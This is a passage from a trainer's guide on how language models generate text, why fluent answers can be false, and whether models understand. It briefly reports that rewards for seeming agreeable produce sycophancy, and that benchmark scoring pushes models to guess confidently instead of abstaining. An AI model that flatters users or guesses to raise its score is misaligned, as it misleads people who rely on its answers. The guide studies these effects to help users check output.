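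Textbooks call the actual next token the "correct" one, and trainers should explain that this means only that it matches the training text. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the correct token there, and training makes it more probable. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 per cent of comparable passages continued with Canberra and 30 per cent with Sydney, the best prediction would give Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3.

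The formula has no term for truth, but truth still has a large influence because people who write about Australia mostly get its capital right. So a model can answer many questions correctly without anyone having entered the answers.

### A model small enough to build by hand

Participants can do a version of this training with pencil and paper. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, describe the oldest kind of language model, which estimates probabilities by counting words. It looks up the last few words in its training text and counts what followed them:

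P(next word | last three words) = count(last three words + next word) / count(last three words)

The training text can be as small as three true sentences:

- Curie was born in 1867.
- Einstein was born in 1879.
- Darwin was born in 1809.

To complete "Einstein was born in", the model uses only the last three words, "was born in". These words occur three times in the training text, followed by a different year each time. The model therefore gives each year a probability of one third and completes the sentence wrongly two times in three.

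If the model writes whole sentences from scratch, it can start with any of the three names and end with any of the three years. That makes nine sentences, each with a probability of one ninth. All nine are grammatical, but only three are true, and the six false ones never appeared in the training text. Greedy decoding would not help because the three years tie, and a program that broke ties by taking the first year on the list would give 1867 for all three names.

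Using the last four words fixes this case. "Einstein was born in" occurs once, followed by 1879, so the right year now has a probability of 1.

A trainer can then ask for the birth year of the mathematician Emmy Noether. "Noether was born in" never occurs in the training text, so the formula divides zero by zero. The usual remedy is to use only the last three words, but this gives the same three years as before, and all are wrong because Noether was born in 1882. Using more words doesn't help either, since the training text contains nothing about Noether. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays missing from the training data as an example of facts that pretraining cannot teach a model.

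The exercise could strengthen the database picture that the trainer wants to replace, because a model made of counts is a look-up table. Counting also fails on ordinary prose. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, people constantly write new sentences, so even the whole web is too small to contain most long passages more than once, if at all. A large language model avoids the problem by calculating with vectors. It can give sensible scores to the possible next words after a sentence that nobody has written before, because the sentence resembles others in the training text.

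This ability also makes wrong answers harder to notice. Given "Noether, who took her doctorate in 1907, was born in", a large model with no other information about her would probably favour the early 1880s over 1809. The estimate is reasonable, but the model would still produce an exact year, and a wrong year close to the truth is more convincing than one seventy years out.

### What developers add

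The basic account describes a model after pretraining, usually called a *base model*, which few researchers ever use. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists.

Post-training turns the model into one that answers requests. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people wrote roughly 13,000 such examples. Developers then collect judgements, usually from people, about which of two responses is better, and adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more probable. After post-training, the model still computes vectors and scores, applies the softmax and draws each token as before.

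A base model's probabilities estimate how a given kind of text would continue. After post-training, they also reflect what raters liked, so "plausible" means more than resembling text on the web. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, so training can make it more probable where it is appropriate. Training can also make agreement more probable, and Barolo traces sycophancy partly to rewards for seeming agreeable.

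Developers also place instructions, called a *system prompt*, before whatever the user types, so two chatbots built on the same model can respond differently to the same question. System prompts are often long; Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words.

Reasoning models generate a passage of intermediate text before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code, and reward responses that end correctly. The extra text helps because a model performs a fixed number of steps for each token, so a one-word answer leaves little room for calculation. Each intermediate token brings another round of calculation and becomes input for the rest. If r stands for a possible passage of reasoning:

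P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Suppose that nine times in ten the model first writes that Sydney is the largest city but the parliament sits in Canberra, after which "Canberra" has a probability of 0.99. One time in ten it instead writes about Sydney as Australia's leading city, and the probability of "Canberra" falls to 0.30. Overall, "Canberra" has a probability of about 0.92, compared with 0.71 without reasoning. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why reasoning helps on average and can still lead a model to the wrong answer.

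Reasoning text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and participants will read it that way. Bilinski and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning improved results even when the model was not using the steps it stated. A trainer can recommend checking the steps for errors, but sound steps do not prove that the model relied on them.

Retrieval changes the model's input but not its parameters. If software finds a biography of Noether and places it before the question, the context includes the text "born in 1882", and attention can give it a large weight. This fills the gap that more words of context could not fill in the three-sentence model. The model can still misread the biography or take a date from the wrong paragraph.

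When a model uses tools, some of the text comes from outside it. In Barolo's example, a user asks a model about today's weather in Vienna. On its own, the model could only invent a forecast or decline. With a weather tool, it can generate a short structured request that names the tool and the city, and the tool's reply becomes part of its input. A calculator or a code interpreter works the same way, and its output is as reliable as the program that produced it. The model can still make the wrong request or misreport the result, and the tool's output will not reveal either error.

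When participants use an agent, they see a mix of tokens the model generated and text that other programs inserted. It helps to teach them to ask which is which. A number from a statistics package may look identical to one in the model's summary of that output, but only the package computed its number from the data.

### "It is only autocomplete"

Somebody will probably say that a chatbot is just autocomplete, and the trainer should agree with part of this. A phone keyboard suggests a next word and a chatbot generates a next token, both using probabilities, so the claim is correct as a description of how the chatbot produces output.

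Saying that a language model predicts the next word leaves out what it has to compute to predict well. Around 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon studied a game in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the right word and moves on. Grammar is enough for some guesses, but a player needs some physics to do well on a physics textbook. Jurafsky and Martin give similar examples. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and completing "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" requires knowing a fact about literature.

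A model could have memorised both of those answers, so multiplying two eight-digit numbers is a better test. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of such numbers, more than 500 times the number of tokens in Llama's training text, so no model can have seen most of their products in training. A model that reliably predicted the digits after the equals sign would have to calculate them somehow, and "autocomplete" would still correctly describe what it did. Whether such calculation ever amounts to understanding depends partly on what researchers find inside the networks.

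Kalai and colleagues write that, statistically, the view of language models as autocomplete matters no more than the fact that human speakers also produce one word at a time. This is because, by the chain rule of probability, any way of producing whole texts, including a novelist's, implies some probability for each next word after each possible beginning. We can therefore describe any writer as a next-word predictor, so the description tells us very little about the writer.

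The comparison between speech and generated text is useful in class but easy to take too far. Kalai and colleagues make it in an argument about the causes of errors, and they explicitly set computation aside. Speech and generated text both arrive in sequence, but people usually have something in mind before they speak, and the shared sequence doesn't show whether a model has anything comparable. The amount of computation also matters in practice, as the success of reasoning models shows.

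The slogan is weaker as a description of how developers train models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. He calls training such a predictor equivalent to training a compressor. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) explains that the two are equivalent because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits anyone with the same model needs to store it. In the Australian example, storing "Canberra" takes about half a bit and storing "Melbourne" takes almost five.

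Prediction has improved quickly by this measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

But the same data suggest that prediction is only part of the explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly as base models, although they were released nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates this effect for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good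 base models, scores on a general index of capability rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. Still, much of what researchers use today comes from training that rewards a whole answer, which "predicting the next word" describes poorly.

### Simplifications that help and simplifications that mislead

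No trainer can avoid simplifying. These statements are safe if the trainer is ready to qualify them when somebody asks:

- "The model works with words." It works with tokens, at about 1,300 per 1,000 English words by the estimate in Third Bit's *How LLMs Work*, a set of lesson notes for data analysts. The difference matters for prices, for spelling and for languages other than English.
- "It rolls a loaded die for each word." This is a good picture of the draw, provided the trainer adds that the model calculates a new die every time.
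- "Attention picks out the relevant earlier words." The weights are numbers that training found useful for prediction, and what looks relevant to a person may get little weight.
- "The model does not look its answers up." This is true of the model alone, without retrieval.

Other statements sound similar but lead to wrong expectations. Several of them come from otherwise useful teaching material.

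- "It always gives the most plausible continuation." The lesson notes from Third Bit include this, but a random draw often produces something else. Even greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and two equally likely endings, so that each complete text has 0.3. A second opening has 0.4 and a single ending, which gives 0.4. Greedy decoding takes the opening with 0.6 and ends up with a less probable text.
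- "It has no mechanism to refuse to answer." This is also in the notes. Post-training supplies one, as anybody in the class can confirm when a chatbot declines a request. It is more accurate to say that models do not abstain as often as they should.
- "Confidence in tone is not correlated with accuracy." Users should not rely on tone, but the claim is too strong. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's own probabilities, people judged the answers better.
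- "In training, the model guesses a word and finds out whether it was right." Barolo describes training as comparing a sampled token with the correct one. Training involves no draw. The loss depends on how much probability the actual next token received, so a model that gave "Canberra" 0.71 still has something to correct, although its top choice was right.
- "It can only be right by accident." Citizens and Technology Lab's *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026) explains clearly that training fits a model to be right on average. It then argues that a system unable to tell correct statements from incorrect ones "cannot produce a correct statement, except by accident". But a printed tide table cannot tell correct times from incorrect ones either, and its times are right because somebody calculated them from the movements of the moon and sun. The word-count model with four words of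 context gives Einstein's birth year correctly every time because its training text did. A participant who believes that correct answers are accidents will have no way to explain why a model gets most questions about a well-documented subject right, and no reason to expect more errors on an obscure one.

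## Explaining why plausible text can be false

Cleaner training data would not stop a language model from generating false statements. The word-count model with three words of context was trained on three true sentences, but six of the nine sentences it could generate were false. This will surprise participants who blame hallucinations on faulty entries in a database, and a trainer can show them that the problem isn't limited to toy models.

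Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a general version of the result in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They open with a question they asked three chatbots in November 2025: "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Each wrong answer fits the letters reasonably well, and none of the chatbots abstained or asked for context.

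### From judging a text to writing one

The proof links writing a text to judging whether a text is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into *valid* and *erroneous* ones. Valid texts contain no errors, and "I don't know" counts as valid. When the subject is hallucination, erroneous texts contain at least one plausible falsehood. Including gibberish as well wouldn't change the result.

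They then set up a test called *is-it-valid*. Half of the texts in the test come from the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are erroneous texts drawn at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If there are |E| erroneous texts, the model classifies a text as valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The *misclassification rate* is the share of the test that ends up on the wrong side. With |V| for the number of valid texts, the theorem is:

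Error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an erroneous text. The term |V|/|E|, the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, is usually small because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".

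The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. If the texts with a probability above 1/|E| together make up 60 per cent of the training distribution and 63 per cent of what the model writes, δ is 0.03.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. If the model wrongly accepts an erroneous text, it must have given that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it will write the text at least that often. Erroneous texts share half of the test equally, so this text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

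The model may also wrongly reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 10 per cent of the training distribution, and so 5 per cent of the test. If the model is well calibrated, low-probability texts also make up about 10 per cent of its own output. Nearly all of that 10 per cent must be erroneous, because there are few valid texts and each of those rejected has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

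Participants can check the theorem on the word-count model. It has three valid sentences and six erroneous ones, so the threshold is 1/6. The model gives every sentence a probability of 1/9, which is below the threshold, so it rejects all nine. It misclassifies the three valid sentences, which make up half of the test, and δ is zero because no sentence passes the threshold. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 3/6 = 0.5, and the model's actual error rate is 6/9, or 0.67. With four words of context, the model classifies every sentence correctly and makes no errors.

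This argument holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. Real training data do contain falsehoods, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the bound.

The argument needs a small δ, and pretraining tends to produce one. If the texts above the threshold made up 60 per cent of the training distribution but only 50 per cent of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training would push the model in that direction. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error, but its δ would be close to 1 and it would predict text very poorly.

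### Facts that follow no pattern

How often a model misclassifies depends on what it has to judge. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples. Counting letters also follows a rule, but a model that reads tokens rather than individual letters may represent that rule badly, for example when counting the r's in "strawberry".

Birthdays follow no such rule, so knowing a million of them does not help anyone work out the next. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

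For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who wanted to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed. He used the species that appeared once in a sample as a guide to the equally rare species that did not appear at all. Suppose an ornithologist identifies 1,000 birds in a forest, and 50 of them are the only bird of their species on the list. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent.

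In the simplest setting, each question has one right answer, chosen at random, so no other fact gives a clue to it. With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E| now for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

Error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates and 100 million training examples, the second term is 2/364, or 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4 and the square root is 10,000, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least 0.18 minus δ. The theorem also shows that some perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 0.201 on the same data, so "about the singleton rate" is a good summary with this many examples. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would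 be 0.90 and the lower bound would be negative, so it would not rule out any error rate.

The errors in the theorem come from birthdays that never appeared in the training data, and the number of singletons is used to estimate how many of those there are. This does not mean that models get a fact wrong if they saw it only once. A model may well remember a birthday from a single obituary.

A calibrated model can't abstain on all of these, because it has to match the training data. If people rarely write "I don't know when she was born", the model will rarely write it either. Adding some abstentions to the data would not solve the problem, since the theorem already allows for them.

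Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is practically zero, so the bound no longer implies any errors. The same is true of Einstein's birthday, but models are more likely to get a birthday wrong when the person's only public record is a local obituary. Kalai and colleagues add that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

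References fit this account less well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical article appears on a personal page, in a CV and in other people's bibliographies. Its singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store such details less well than a database of titles would. This explanation was made after the fact, but it is reasonable. A reference also has many parts that all have to be right. If a model got each of six details right 95 per cent of the time, independently, about one reference in four would contain a mistake.

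Other causes fall outside the birthday argument. Models can repeat common misconceptions from their training data. An unusual question, such as whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead, can produce a wrong answer because it resembles a familiar one. Some questions, such as what a well-encrypted message says, are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

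The *Nature* article builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala. They showed that a calibrated model must hallucinate at roughly the rate of the *missing mass*, which is the probability that a new statement from the same source does not appear in the training data. This raises the question of whether a model could avoid these hallucinations by giving up calibration.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that this alone would not be enough. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In their framework all training statements are true, so every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that, with high probability, a model that produces new statements will also produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. In the earlier work, the bound weakened as the training data grew unless one made an additional assumption.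 They show without this assumption that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

The proof also assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training data. The second assumption suits arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but not arithmetic, because a model that has learned to multiply can correctly give a product that nobody has ever written down. A trainer should therefore present the result as one about arbitrary facts, not as proof that everything new from a model is suspect.

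Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem shows that a model can't both avoid hallucinating and stay calibrated to its training text. Developers can give up calibration, and post-training often reduces it. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that calibration was good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning. In a plain-language summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no available answer, but a model can abstain on those.

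### Why guessing survives post-training

Developers can train a model to abstain, yet models still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 5 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none. A student in an exam without negative marking faces the same choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it less credit than an answer with factual errors.

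Two OpenAI models show how much this matters. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of its responses are wrong. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini reached 21.8 per cent and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, so o4-mini's original lead came from its greater tendency to guess.

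The obvious remedy is to take points off for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L. That is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L) = t

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold, t, to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold.) Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

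Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring affects the case for using a method that reduces hallucinations. They ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the researchers kept the first one; otherwise, they replaced it with "I don't know".

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
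|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and are accurate to about one percentage point. The check removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, but the model's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who wanted to rank first on accuracy would leave the check out.

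With a penalty of one point, the check raises Gemini 3 Pro's score even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the scoring in the prompt also lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check helped all four models at every penalty. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 with a penalty of one point, and from 0.71 to 0.73 with no penalty. The procedure was different with no penalty, as the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

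The experiment measures an incentive. It doesn't measure how often developers have rejected a good method because of that incentive, although they do advertise their benchmark scores. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and blaming the field's shared benchmarks is convenient for a developer, but the arithmetic is correct regardless.

Researchers rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be for them. They could try it, since the four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

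Shoufan and Esmaeil found that students often test an answer by asking the same model again, and the consistency check is relevant to this habit too. Disagreement between two independent answers is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model can repeat the same mistake. After the check, Gemini 3 Pro still gave wrong answers to 9 per cent of all the questions, or about one in eight of those it answered.

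### Signals inside the model

Before a model produces a word, it already contains some information about whether to abstain from answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this information in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer.

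For each question, the researchers compared the model's highest score for any first token that begins an answer, such as the start of "According to", with its highest score for any first token that begins an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure". In 97.6 per cent of cases, the gap between the two scores matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

The gap also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the larger gap in favour of answering about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But the scores favoured an answer for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

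Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small part of each network, typically about 5 per cent of its attention heads and other components. The components that push towards an answer mostly act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstention tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier that used the activity of these components made the right choice 81 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the model's own scores did. It also cut needless abstentions from 32 to 13 per cent.

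That is good evidence that a model can have a usable warning signal and answer anyway. It does not explain every hallucination, because the study left out wrong answers to answerable questions, and a wrong birthday is usually one of these. The models were also much smaller than the commercial ones most researchers use.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist. Six models hallucinated 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2 per cent when asked whether it existed. Rates varied between models, from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. A researcher who meets an unfamiliar term could therefore ask a model whether it exists before asking what it means, though on these figures the answer would still be wrong about one time in six.

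Using such signals in practice is harder than finding them. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried two approaches with Qwen3-14B, an open model. Reinforcement learning with penalties for errors brought no consistent improvement. A separate selector, which estimated whether each answer was correct and withheld the doubtful ones, worked better. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9 per cent of questions with the selector, compared with 20.2 per cent with a simpler confidence filter. The error rate among those answers was also lower, at 14.5 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. On a second set of questions, not used to train the selector, the system still scored worse than one that always abstained.

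### How often current models are wrong

Anyone who quotes a hallucination rate should say what it is a percentage of. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each answered 38.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Llama abstained much more often, so it hallucinated on 30 per cent of all questions, compared with 58.7 per cent for Gemma, a difference that accuracy alone does not show.

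The most useful current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health, science and software, and require short, exact answers that only an expert would know. Models have no search or other tools, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades the responses.

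The benchmark has three main measures:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partly correct answers and abstentions.
- The *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, out of all questions.

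The hallucination rate is the measure that people most often misread. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions, got 67.2 per cent right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6 per cent. For every 1,000 questions, these figures imply about 672 right answers, 238 wrong ones, 24 partly right ones and 66 abstentions, so the hallucination rate is not the share of its answers that were wrong.

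| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 238 / 1,000 | 24% |
| Questions the model attempted | 238 / 934 | 25% |
| Questions it did not get right | 238 / 328 | 73% |

A researcher who has just received an answer needs the middle row, which gives the chance that an answer to this kind of question is wrong. The bottom row describes what the model does when it lacks the right answer. Fable 5.1 usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

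Other current models behave quite differently. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. On this version, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, so it gets about 59 per cent of the questions right and about 5 per cent wrong, and mostly abstains on the rest. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

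A researcher who will check every answer may want the model that is right more often, but one who is likely to copy an answer into a grant proposal is safer with the model that abstains.

Accuracy has risen quickly. In the first results, from November 2025, the best models got 39 per cent right, and only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. On the old version of the test, the top accuracy later rose to 57 per cent with GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis, and then to 67 per cent with Fable 5.1. Hallucination rates have not fallen correspondingly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50 per cent, because it answered more often when uncertain.

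These percentages are useful for comparing models, and for showing a class that even the most accurate model on the market can give a wrong answer to one question in five. They don't measure how often a model errs in a researcher's everyday work, because Artificial Analysis chose questions that are hard for leading models, and most chatbots can search the web.

### The statement to teach

A good lesson has to leave room for that accuracy and still explain why a well-written answer needs checking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does both in one line:

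Odds of true after reading = odds of true before × P(fluent | true) / P(fluent | false)

On the September figures for Fable 5.1, the odds that an answer is right rather than wrong are 672 to 238, or about 2.8 to 1. If the model's false answers are as fluent as its true ones, seeing that an answer is fluent doesn't change those odds.

The fraction can be larger for human writers. If a student writes fluently in 90 per cent of correct answers but only 30 per cent of incorrect ones, the fraction is 3, and fluent writing would raise the same odds to about 8.5 to 1.

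A trainer could tell the class, "These tools are often right, and they are getting better, but you can't judge whether an answer is true by how well it reads."

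## Explaining the dispute over whether models understand

Some universities have already told their researchers that language models do not understand. *Generative AI and research integrity*, an April 2024 guide from Radboud University's Faculty of Arts, describes the tools as relying on "probabilistic prediction instead of reasoning and understanding" and concludes that nobody should treat their output as trustworthy or reliable. The University of Edinburgh says on a March 2026 web page about accuracy that generative AI "cannot reason or 'understand' truth" because it works with probabilities.

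Both universities are right that researchers should check the output, but it is less clear what they are denying. Edinburgh could mean that a model has no contact with the things it writes about, that nothing inside it corresponds to the subject, or that it will fail at tasks a knowledgeable person could do. These are different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

### Three senses of "understand"

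As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody has a rigorous definition of "understanding" that everyone accepts. A trainer can still separate three things that people commonly mean by it:

- *Grounding* is whatever connects words to the things they are about, such as perception, action or shared use. Somebody who has cracked open a coconut has a connection to coconuts that a reader of recipes may lack.
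- An *internal model* represents how the parts of a subject fit together, and the system uses it to work out answers. A chess player who follows a game by ear, keeping track of the pieces without seeing the board, has one.
- *Competence* is reliable performance across varied tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Examiners mostly test for this, because they can't look inside a candidate's head.

A chess program represents the board and plays better than any human, yet few people would say it knows what a knight is. A toddler who loves bananas has plenty of contact with them but knows no botany.

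The internal model is closest to what philosophers of knowledge usually mean by understanding. According to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), these philosophers increasingly distinguish understanding from having true beliefs, because understanding involves grasping how things explain one another. Some participants will mean consciousness instead, which is a separate question that a course on checking output can leave out.

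### The case against understanding

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument in 1980. He imagined somebody who can't read Chinese sitting in a closed room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules specify which characters to send back, based only on the characters' shapes. The replies could pass for a native speaker's, but the person has no idea what any of them mean. Searle concluded that following formal rules, which is all a computer program does, can't be enough for understanding.

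Many critics reply that the person is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, so perhaps the room as a whole understands it. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics respond that the memorised rules might form a second system in the same head, one that does understand. The argument has advanced little beyond this point in decades.

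*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, objects to Searle's choice of Chinese as the unintelligible language, given how many people speak it. A trainer can use an invented script instead, so that the example also works for participants who read Chinese.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated this worry as the *symbol grounding problem*. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more symbols. Harnad argued that some symbols have to connect to something outside language, such as what a person sees or does, before any of them can mean anything.

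Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this reasoning to language models. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes one person's place. It can keep up a friendly chat, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the imitation fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words to circumstances the octopus cannot observe.

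The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. The system learns only from *form*, meaning the marks or sounds of a language.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
3. Form alone does not supply that connection.

It follows that the system cannot learn meaning. Bender and Koller say that it has "a priori no way" to do so, which means that more text or a larger network would not help, even in principle.

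The octopus example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the octopus learns only from two people's letters, while a language model's training text includes a great many descriptions of coconuts, ropes and bears. Current models therefore give sensible advice about objects they have had no contact with. Bender and Koller can accept this and say that the imitation has improved. Their conclusion rests on their premises rather than on the octopus example, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

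### Objections to the premises

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that meaning may come from how concepts relate to each other and does not depend on a link to things. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both are meaningful. Something is a postage stamp because of how it relates to payment, letters and delivery, so it need not be paper. It could be a barcode, or a scent in a postal service run by ants.

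Philosophers call this a concept's *conceptual role*. In physics, for example, people can reason productively with F = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration, without knowing what mass ultimately is. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters and payment already has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, meaning which colours resemble which. They don't say that models have all of human meaning. Their octopus knows some things about coconuts, but not what they look like.

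*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human concepts get their roles partly from perception and social practice, so copying the relations between concepts would not copy their meaning. This objection is stronger for "coconut" than for "prime number", because people also understand prime numbers almost entirely through relations.

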